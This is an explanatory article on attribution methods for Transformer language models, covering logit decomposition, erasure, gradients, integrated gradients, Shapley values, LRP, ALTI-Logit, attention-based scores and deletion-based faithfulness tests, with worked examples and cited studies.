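# Using attribution to analyse how Transformer language models solve tasks, and the limits of what it shows

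## Attribution scores and mechanisms

Attribution methods take one output of a language model, such as the next word it predicts, and score how much each part of the input or the model contributed to it. Researchers use these scores to find out why a summary contains an invented fact, which part of a prompt led to a harmful answer, or how a model handles grammar and arithmetic. Language models do a lot of computation that never appears in their text, and *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes tracing an output back to that computation as still an open problem.

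### One prompt through a Transformer

The Transformer is the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, Gemini and most other large language models. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a teaching tool that runs GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, in a web browser. The model predicts what comes next after a prompt such as "Data visualization empowers users to".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For instance, "empowers" becomes "em" and "powers". The model then uses a table to look up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text.

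From the embedding onward, every token position carries a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each later part of the model reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing itself, and through it an early part of the model can influence any later part.

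Those parts, or components, come in two kinds. An attention head moves information between positions. At the last token of the prompt, "to", a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a key at every position up to that point. The better a key matches, the larger the attention weight for its position. The head then mixes further lists, called values, from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream at "to". Information about "visualization" can therefore reach the position where the model makes its prediction. Elhage and colleagues point out that separate weight matrices control where a head takes information from and what information it takes.

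An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its neurons as pattern detectors, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds. Large models stack many layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

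After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For the example prompt, "visualize" gets a higher probability than "create" and "see". The model then adds a token to the text and repeats the process.

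Because the stream is a sum and the last multiplication is linear, the logit of a token *w* splits into one term per component:

logit(*w*) = embedding · u(*w*) + Σ (head output · u(*w*)) + Σ (MLP output · u(*w*))

Here u(*w*) is the column for *w*, and all outputs are from the final position. The formula leaves out the scale of the final normalisation step, and the split is exact if we treat that scale as a constant. We can therefore calculate the direct share of every head and every MLP block in the logit. That share can understate a component's importance, because a head also affects the logit through later components, and those effects are counted in their terms.

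### What an attribution score measures

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution as a function that assigns a score to each part of something for a given output. The parts may be pieces of the input, components of the model or examples from its training data. Scores for training examples concern how the model was formed, while scores for inputs and components concern how the trained model produces one output. These latter scores measure, according to a given method, how much one input token or internal part contributed to a chosen output. They mean little until the analyst has chosen the output, the parts that can receive a score and the comparison to make.

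Attribution scores depend on which output the analyst chooses to explain. Ferrando and colleagues use the prompt "A report about the Impressionists" and ask why the model continues with "has" instead of "have". If the analyst explains the logit of "has" alone, the scores combine every reason for that word, including reasons that favour "have" just as much. If the analyst explains the difference between the two logits, the shared reasons cancel and the scores reflect the grammatical choice. For example, a head that adds 2 to both logits scores 2 for the logit of "has" and 0 for the difference.

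Even a seemingly minor choice, such as whether to explain a token's logit or its log-probability, can change how an attribution method ranks prompt tokens. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied the attribution method Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, on 120 factual questions, explaining the same answer tokens both ways. The two rankings of prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order.

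The choice of which parts of the input can receive scores is easy to overlook, because a language model's output becomes part of its input. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When it predicts "noir", its input already includes its own words "Le chien est". If those words can receive scores, they receive much of the attribution, since they help to determine which word can follow. If only the prompt can receive scores, the attribution goes to "black". Both results are correct, but they measure different things. On the 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. Formatting tokens received another 36%, much of it on the opening token, which carries no content. Reading these figures as a measure of how much the question mattered to the answer is an error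 that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

A contribution is always relative to some alternative. The alternative may be a baseline, meaning a reference input such as all-zero embeddings, or a foil token, meaning an answer the model did not give, like "have" above. It may also be a corrupted prompt, which keeps the wording but changes the decisive detail, such as "Rome is in" instead of "Paris is in". The two runs then differ in little other than what determines which country the model names.

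Researchers give attribution scores to input tokens, model components and features. Scores for input tokens might show that "report" favours "has" and "Impressionists" favours "have". Scores for components show which heads and MLP blocks contributed to the model's preference between the two verbs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) explains that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a model has more to represent than it has neurons. This makes single neurons poor units of explanation, so researchers train an auxiliary network to re-express the model's activations (the numbers its parts produce as it runs) as a set of directions called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The older literature also uses "feature" for a piece of the input, so "feature attribution" in Zhang and colleagues means scores for tokens or pixels.

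The same techniques serve at every level, and all of them involve a compromise. Arora and colleagues sort the methods for internal parts into three families:

- Interventions change one part and measure the effect. They give direct causal evidence, but each part needs its own run of the model, and a complete account of how *n* parts interact would need 2ⁿ runs.
- Gradient methods estimate the effect of every part in a single backward pass through the network. The estimates can miss parts that matter.
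- Mask learning trains a set of switches to find which parts the model can do without. Training can be unstable and needs careful tuning.

### Dependence, location and algorithm

Attribution scores can be exact and still reveal little about how a system computes its output. Suppose a shop till scans bread at £2, cheese at £5 and apples at £3, and displays £10. Without the cheese, the total would be £5 lower. Each item's price is its exact attribution score, and the scores add up to the total. But the till might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, convert everything to binary, or look up sums in a stored table. The totals and scores would be the same for all three methods, so they don't show which one the till uses.

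The scanning experiment shows completely what the output depended on, but leaves open where in the machine the computation happened and what algorithm the machine carried out.

To find the location, the analyst has to intervene inside the model. Ablation means switching off a part and measuring what changes. The analyst may set an attention head's output to zero or, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes, replace it with its average over many inputs, which lowers the risk of pushing the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Activation patching, a related method, replaces the part's output with its output from a different prompt. Ablation can miss duplicate heads, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, and both look unimportant until the analyst removes them together.

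Knowing where a computation happens doesn't reveal the algorithm, as Jonas and Kording (2017) showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in several early home computers, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time to see whether it could still start three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest mattered to only one game, but none was a "Donkey Kong transistor" specialised for that game. The transistors make up simple general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that some games need and others don't. Jonas and Kording add that the experiment might have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat one operation over and over. Language-model researchers can do this by writing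 hundreds of prompts that all call for the same small task.

A mechanism is the series of steps by which a system computes its output from its input. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka borrow a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) contrasts this with accounts that only redescribe the phenomenon. By this definition of a mechanism, a list of important attention heads identifies parts but not their operations, and shows little of their organisation. *Mechanistic?* (2024) gives a narrow definition of mechanistic research that excludes studies of inputs and outputs alone. Some researchers go further and require a complete causal path from input to output.

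In language models, the usual candidate for a mechanism is a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them through the residual stream. A circuit is a small part of this graph that is responsible for a given behaviour. It gives more information than a list of scores because it includes the connections between components. The analyst has to establish separately what passes along a connection and what each component does with it.

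Attribution scores can rule out algorithms. For example, if changing "report" to "reports" left the model's preference for "has" unchanged, the model could not be matching the verb to its subject. Scores show what an output depended on, but identifying the algorithm that produced it is harder, because several algorithms may fit the same scores, as in the till example.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

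In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the faithfulness of an explanation, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. People often confuse these two standards for judging explanations. If a model solves a problem in a way no person would, a faithful explanation will look odd.

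Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are persuasive but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions that come with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights reflect nothing about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality.

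Work on circuits uses the word for a specific measurement. In the version Arora and colleagues use, the analyst keeps the circuit running normally and replaces the output of every other component with its output on a corrupted prompt. The analyst then records *D*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the alternative:

faithfulness = (*D* with the circuit − *D* with every component replaced) / (*D* of the full model − *D* with every component replaced)

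A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference, and 0 means that it contributes nothing. The value exceeds 1 when the discarded components had been reducing that preference. The benchmark this formula comes from covers four open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, all far smaller than the leading commercial systems. A circuit can score close to 1 even when the analyst is wrong about what its components do, because the ratio only tests whether the analyst has found the right components.

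Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or range of inputs. Researchers also disagree about how to test faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect measures that make different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. An explanation can pass one test and fail another, so readers can't interpret a claim of faithfulness without knowing which test was used.

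## Scoring the tokens of a prompt

Every method for scoring the tokens of a prompt x estimates how a chosen number f(x), such as the logit of the predicted word, depends on each token. The methods differ mainly in whether they compare the prompt with one that lacks the token, a slightly altered prompt, or an empty baseline.

### Removing tokens

The most direct method is erasure. The analyst removes token *s*, runs the model again and records the change:

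erasure(*s*) = f(x) − f(x without *s*)

Erasure needs *n* extra runs of the model for a prompt of *n* tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses erasure, which it calls leave-one-out, as the reference that methods needing less computation should approximate. One reason it gives is that erasure depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, so two programs that compute the same function always get the same scores.

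Deleting a token can leave the model with ungrammatical text. Without "report", the prompt "A report about the Impressionists" becomes "A about the Impressionists". The output may then change because the grammar is broken, rather than because the model lost the information that "report" carried. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes a method called ReAGent that instead replaces the token with plausible alternatives. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) averages over all the values the token could have taken. Deletion, replacement and averaging each define a token's absence differently, so their scores differ too.

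Erasure also misses redundancy, as ablation does when attention heads duplicate each other. If a prompt states the same fact twice, both mentions can score close to zero.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast f changes as the numbers in a token's embedding change. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for every token in the prompt, so these methods are far cheaper than erasure. The two simplest scores are:

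gradient norm(*s*) = ‖∇ₛf(x)‖

input × gradient(*s*) = ∇ₛf(x) · xₛ

Here xₛ is the embedding of token *s* and ∇ₛf(x) is the gradient of f with respect to it. The norm measures the gradient's overall size and is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that favours the predicted word from one that counts against it. Input × gradient can be positive or negative. It estimates how much f would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming f changes linearly.

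That assumption fails when the output has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Suppose a film review contains so much praise that a classifier is almost certain it is positive. A small change to any one word barely affects the output, so every gradient is close to zero, even though the words together decided the answer.

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by starting from a baseline x′, such as all-zero embeddings, and moving to the real prompt in small steps. It averages the gradients along the way:

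IG(*s*) = (xₛ − x′ₛ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ₛf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. They require more computation, roughly 50 to 300 passes through the model according to Bau Lab. The points along the straight line are mixtures of embeddings and may not correspond to actual words.

Choosing a baseline is a bigger difficulty. Analysts use zero embeddings, padding tokens or average embeddings, and these can produce very different scores. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that an analyst who doesn't already know the right explanation has no criterion for choosing among them.

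### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a prompt, imagine adding the tokens one at a time in random order and recording how much f changes when token *s* arrives. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

φ(*s*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ f(S with *s*) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of tokens that leaves out *s*, and f(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are present. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total, interchangeable players must score the same, a player who never changes anything must score zero, and when games are added together, each player's scores must add too.

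These guarantees take a lot of computation. The exact calculation needs f for all 2ⁿ sets of tokens, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 tokens (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Twenty tokens require more than a million evaluations. Analysts therefore sample random orders and accept some error.

The definition of Shapley values also doesn't specify how to treat an absent token. The analyst can replace it with a fixed reference, or average over the tokens likely to appear given the rest of the text. These options generally give different scores when the inputs are correlated, as the words of a sentence nearly always are.

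### Two rules with the same scores

A small example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a filter checks messages for two suspicious words. Let x₁ be 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it isn't, and let x₂ do the same for the second. The filter could follow either of two rules:

- OR flags a message that contains at least one of the words: f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂).
- AND flags a message only if it contains both: f = x₁x₂.

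A message arrives with both words, so the input is (1,1) and both rules output 1. The baseline is (0,0), where both output 0.

With erasure, removing the first word leaves the output of OR at 1, because the second word is enough, so the first word scores 1 − 1 = 0. The output of AND drops to 0, so the first word scores 1 − 0 = 1. The second word gets the same scores by symmetry.

At (1,1), the gradient of OR with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂ = 0, and the gradient of AND is x₂ = 1. Input × gradient multiplies each gradient by x₁, which is 1, so the scores are also 0 and 1.

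Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from (0,0) to (1,1) through the points (α,α). The gradient of OR there is 1 − α, which falls from 1 to 0, and the gradient of AND is α, which rises from 0 to 1, so both average 0.5.

A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over both possible orders. Under OR, whichever word comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Under AND, the first changes nothing and the second raises the output to 1. Each word comes first in one order and second in the other, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5 under both rules.

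| Method | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Input × gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values show that both words mattered, but they don't distinguish the two rules. Erasure does, but its score of (0,0) for OR is misleading on its own, because a filter that flagged every message would get the same score.

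Comparing against a second baseline can help. Sarpong and Commey repeat the AND calculation with the baseline (1,0), where the first word is already present, and integrated gradients gives (0,1). The same calculation for OR gives (0,0), because adding the second word changes nothing. An analyst can find the rule for two words by trying all four combinations, but a prompt of several hundred tokens has too many combinations to try.

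### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It starts with f(x), divides it among the neurons in the layer below, divides each of those shares again, and continues until it reaches the tokens. The shares are called relevance, and the conservation rule requires them to add up to the same total in every layer:

Σ R (tokens) = Σ R (layer 1) = … = Σ R (last layer) = f(x)

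In a linear layer, each neuron passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron *i* sent to neuron *j*, zⱼ is the total that *j* received, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron with relevance 8 received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, those two neurons get relevance 6 and 2. Constant terms in the network, called biases, absorb some relevance, so the totals match exactly only if we ignore the biases.

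Attention is harder to handle because a head multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the prompt. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that this dependence and the normalisation layers both break conservation. One solution, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and sends all the relevance through the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds two rules and sends some of the relevance through the weights too.

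The first covers products, and gives each factor half of the relevance. Suppose one number in a head's output is O = Σᵢ AᵢVᵢ, where Aᵢ is the attention weight on position *i* and Vᵢ is the value there. Ignoring the stabiliser ε, the rule is:

R(Aᵢ) = R(Vᵢ) = [ AᵢVᵢ / 2O ] · R(O)

An attention weight affects every number in the head's output, so its total relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from those numbers. AttnLRP also uses this rule to divide relevance between queries and keys.

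The second rule covers the softmax, which turns the query–key comparisons Zᵢ into attention weights:

R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ · [ R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ Σₖ R(Aₖ) ]

Arras and colleagues show that this rule is the same as applying input × gradient to the softmax alone. The rule doesn't conserve relevance. If every comparison is 0, the head still spreads its attention evenly, and the rule treats that default like a bias.

Whether to credit the attention weights depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the prompt "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", the right continuation is "Evelyn". If the second "Lee" affects the answer only by steering attention heads away from the first "Lee", CP-LRP would give it no credit, because it treats the attention weights as fixed. AttnLRP can credit it through the queries and keys. However, You et al. found that CP-LRP agreed better with erasure than AttnLRP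 did in BERT, an older Transformer, on one of two sentiment datasets. They attribute much of AttnLRP's error to its softmax rule.

Both versions need only one forward and one backward pass. Software has been an obstacle. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) reports that the existing AttnLRP package needs a customised copy of each model it supports. The paper's own version defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and works on any model built from them.

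A deeper problem is that LRP scores depend on how a program arranges its arithmetic. You et al. demonstrate this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, the product rule gives the 4 a score of 12 and the 2 and 3 scores of 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each. Erasure gives every factor a score of 24 in both cases.

The OR filter has the same problem. If the program computes 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), the constant 1 receives all the relevance and both words score 0. If it computes the equivalent x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, each word scores 0.5. Someone studying mechanisms is rarely looking for differences in the order in which a program multiplies three numbers, though they might welcome a method that responds to how a model computes its output as well as to what the output is.

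### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, start from the sum that splits a logit into one term per component and extend it to give scores for tokens. With the attention weights fixed, the output of an attention block is itself a sum with one term for each position it reads from. The contribution of position *j* at layer *l* to the logit of word *w* is therefore:

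Δˡ(*w* ← *j*) = Tˡ(xⱼ) · u(*w*)

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j* as it enters the layer, Tˡ is the transformation the attention block applies to xⱼ before adding the result at the final position, and u(*w*) is the column for *w* in the output matrix.

Position *j* no longer holds only token *j*, however, because earlier layers have mixed in information from other tokens. ALTI-Logit estimates the share mˡ(*j*,*s*) of token *s* in each position entering layer *l*, and uses it to pass the credit back:

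ALTI-Logit(*s*) = Σₗ Σⱼ Δˡ(*w* ← *j*) · mˡ(*j*,*s*)

In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the model predicts "time" after a phrase containing "upon". At one layer, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". "Upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so its score at that layer is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

The method needs two forward passes and no backward pass. It has two main limitations. Like CP-LRP, it doesn't explain why a head attended to the tokens it did. And although it calculates how much each MLP block added to the logit, it doesn't trace that amount back to any token. If an MLP block supplies a fact that the prompt only hints at, the tokens that triggered it get no credit for that contribution.

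### Choosing between two answers

All of these methods have a contrastive version, in which f(x) is the logit of the predicted word *w* minus the logit of a foil token *v*. For erasure, input × gradient and ALTI-Logit, the contrastive score is the score for *w* minus the score for *v*. For example, the contrastive erasure score of "report" is how much removing it lowers the logit of "has", minus how much removing it lowers the logit of "have". The gradient norm has to be calculated from the gradient of the logit difference, because subtracting the two words' gradient norms generally gives a different result.

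Ferrando and colleagues applied these versions to the "has" or "have" example in GPT-2 Small. Contrastive ALTI-Logit picked out "report", the word that determines the verb. Erasure, the gradient norm and input × gradient did not, and they disagreed with one another. This counts in favour of ALTI-Logit only if the model relies on "report", and the rules of English grammar don't show that it does.

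### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights seem suitable as token scores because the model already calculates them and they show how strongly it draws on each position. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this use in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied mostly recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included classifying film reviews and answering questions.

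"Attention is not Explanation" found that attention weights often had little correlation with gradient-based scores. Jain and Wallace also shuffled a trained model's attention weights, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and often found that the prediction barely changed. They argued that if two conflicting sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be *the* explanation for it.

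Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding but disputed the second. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so a trained model might never produce the weights that an analyst inserts by hand. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. Finally, a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

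In their own tests, forcing the model to weight all words equally hardly changed its performance on two news datasets. On one, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) went from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights on such a task is a weak test of whether attention explains the model's output, because the model barely needs attention there.

For the other tasks, they trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. They succeeded, although the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace found by searching text by text. They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The pattern was similar on two of the other three tasks, but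 on the third, about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

These results show that trained attention tends to pick out informative words, but not that the original model relied on those words, since a word can be useful to one network and unimportant to another. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the alternatives they found should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation.

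Raw attention is even harder to interpret in Transformers because they have many heads in many layers, and a large weight on a position in a late layer may reflect information that came from other positions. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by multiplying the weights across layers, but it leaves out the values and the MLP blocks. Combining attention with other signals can help. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises work by Serrano and Smith (2019), who removed words in order of importance until the model changed its decision. Attention multiplied by its gradient gave a better order than attention alone.

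A later approach is to learn which heads give useful signals, because averaging over all heads mixes those signals with useless ones. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave a passage about an American football game to Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three field-goal distances that the model mentioned in its answer, while two heads in other layers attended to apparently unrelated parts of the passage.

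Their method, AT2, gives each head *h* its own coefficient θₕ:

score(*s*) = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(*s*)

Here *s* is a source, such as a sentence in the passage, and aₕ(*s*) is the attention from head *h* to *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random groups of sources from each training example and record the probability that the model produces its original answer. They adjust the coefficients until the scores of the remaining sources predict that probability as well as possible. The coefficients can then be used to score new prompts to the same model without further removals. The scores are about as accurate as those from methods that repeat the removals for every prompt, and they take much less computation.

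AT2 shows that attention weights do contain information about which parts of a prompt matter, but that interventions are needed to find out which heads carry it. Its scores predict the effect of removing part of the text, so they have the same limits as that experiment. AT2 also assumes that the effects of removing several sources add up. In the filter example, fitting a linear model with a constant term to all four combinations of words gives each word a score of 0.5 under both OR and AND, so the scores don't distinguish the two rules.

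### Long answers

Modern models often write many sentences before they reach a conclusion. The simplest way to explain the conclusion is to score the prompt's tokens for their influence on it and discard the scores of the tokens in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) argues that this misses any influence the prompt had through the intermediate steps.

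Given the prompt "Anna buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs. She breaks 5.", a model writes "4 × 6 = 24" and then "24 − 5 = 19". The final step takes the 5 directly from the prompt but the 24 from the model's own first step. Direct scoring may therefore give the prompt's first sentence a low score, even though the answer depends on it.

Walker and Ewetz propose a method called CAGE, which keeps the intermediate scores and follows the influence back through them. It has four steps:

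1. Choose any of the token-scoring methods, and score each sentence the model wrote against everything that came before it, including its own earlier sentences. This gives a table T, in which Tᵢⱼ is the score of sentence *j* for sentence *i*.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its total, so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1: Aᵢⱼ = max(Tᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(Tᵢₖ, 0).
3. Multiply the influences along every path and add up the paths: Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.
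4. Find the row of Y for the sentence to be explained and read off the entries for the prompt. If the explanation covers several sentences, add their rows.

Suppose the first calculation in the egg problem gets 0.9 of its influence from the boxes sentence and 0.1 from the breakages sentence. The second calculation gets 0.1 from the boxes sentence, 0.3 from the breakages sentence and 0.6 from the first calculation. Direct scoring gives the boxes sentence 0.1 and the breakages sentence 0.3. CAGE gives the boxes sentence 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the breakages sentence 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so the boxes sentence now ranks higher.

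Walker and Ewetz call the table of influences an attribution graph. Its nodes are pieces of text, whereas attribution graphs in research on model internals connect learned features.

CAGE was tested on two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 3, all open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five scoring methods for the first step. Faithfulness was measured by removing sentences from the prompt in order of their scores and tracking how quickly the original output became less likely. With the two 8-billion-parameter models, CAGE improved on direct scoring by 11% on average across two datasets, one of questions that need several facts and one that asks the model to list some of the facts in its prompt. On mathematics problems, the average gain across all four models was 16%. CAGE did better in all of these comparisons, but some of the gains were tiny. With one scoring method, Qwen 3 8B's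 result on the listing task moved only from 0.185 to 0.184 (lower is better).

The paper's headline figure of 40% comes from a different test, in which Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences to the mathematics problems and checked whether the scores were spread evenly over the original sentences. The test assumes that the model needed every original sentence to reach its answer.

CAGE also relies on strong simplifications, and Walker and Ewetz present it as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation. Setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that counted against the conclusion, although they report that keeping them made the results much worse. Multiplying scores along a path assumes that the part of a sentence that came from the prompt is also the part that influenced later sentences.

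In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, a model had to list three of five facts, and CAGE attributed the second and third items partly to the prompt sentence that the first item came from. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already listed. But the score would look the same if the model had only copied the first item's format when writing the later ones.

Other methods also trace influence through generated text. As *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes it, FlashTrace (Pan and colleagues, 2026) follows influence back for a limited number of steps. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence through long conversations with AI agents, where direct scoring tends to stop at a recent message instead of reaching the original source. Tracing each message back through its own context improved recovery of links between messages by 23 to 44 percentage points when the underlying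 scores came from AT2 or average attention.

The same study tried a scorer that compares only the meaning of the messages and uses no information from inside the model. On one dataset, tracing step by step raised the share of true sources this scorer found from 58.5% to 80.7%. Some of the benefit of tracing therefore comes from the structure of the conversation, and a method can find the right sources without any evidence of how the model used them.

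## Testing whether token scores find what the model used

Scoring methods often pick out different tokens in the same prompt, so researchers need a way to tell which scores are faithful. They can delete tokens in order of their scores and see how the output changes, or they can design tasks in which they already know which tokens decide the answer.

### Deletion tests

The standard deletion tests come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. The analyst treats the highest-scoring tokens, for instance the top 10%, as the explanation e of a text x. The tests compare the model's confidence f in its original answer before and after deletion:

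comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e alone) − f(x)

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example of a film review that reads "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model is 70% confident that the review is positive. If its confidence drops to 40% without the explanation tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.3. A high value suggests that the explanation contains what the model needed. Sufficiency is usually negative, because most of the text is gone, and a value near zero suggests that the explanation is enough by itself. (ERASER defines sufficiency with the opposite sign.)

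An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose that either "like" or "great" alone would make the model confident. An explanation containing only "great" then has good sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because deleting "great" leaves "like" in the text.

The raw numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison, since deleting almost any words changes the output a little. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares each explanation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The paper tests attention weights and gradients as token scores in seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English classification tasks. Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the original prediction remained. In 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method, the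 explanation beat fewer than half of the random sets. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

### Prompts with holes

The main flaw of deletion tests, which erasure shares, is that the output may change only because a prompt with missing tokens is unlike the text the model was trained on.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual altered text is for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. They counted an altered sentence as abnormal if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the version trained to follow general instructions, deleting high-scoring tokens from film reviews made between 20% and 81% of the sentences abnormal, depending on the attribution method.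 Replacing the tokens with a mask or an unknown-word symbol made at least 93% abnormal. For a version fine-tuned on the reviews, none of these changes made more than 2.3% abnormal, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose rewriting the important tokens instead of deleting them. A second language model replaces the top 10% of tokens with words meant to reverse the classifier's decision while keeping the sentence fluent. If the decision doesn't change, the second model tries again with the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. The better the scores, the fewer tokens it should have to replace. With these rewrites, between 1% and 11% of sentences were abnormal for the instruction-following version.

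On film reviews, with one of the three rewriting models, changing the fine-tuned Gemma's decision took rewriting 33.5% of tokens on average when gradient norm chose the tokens, and 35.5% when erasure did. Random choice needed 44.6%, and integrated gradients did no better, at 45.7%. However, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed integrated gradients with only five steps, far fewer than usual, so this is a weak test of that method. On a news dataset, with the same rewriting model, every method was within about two percentage points of random choice.

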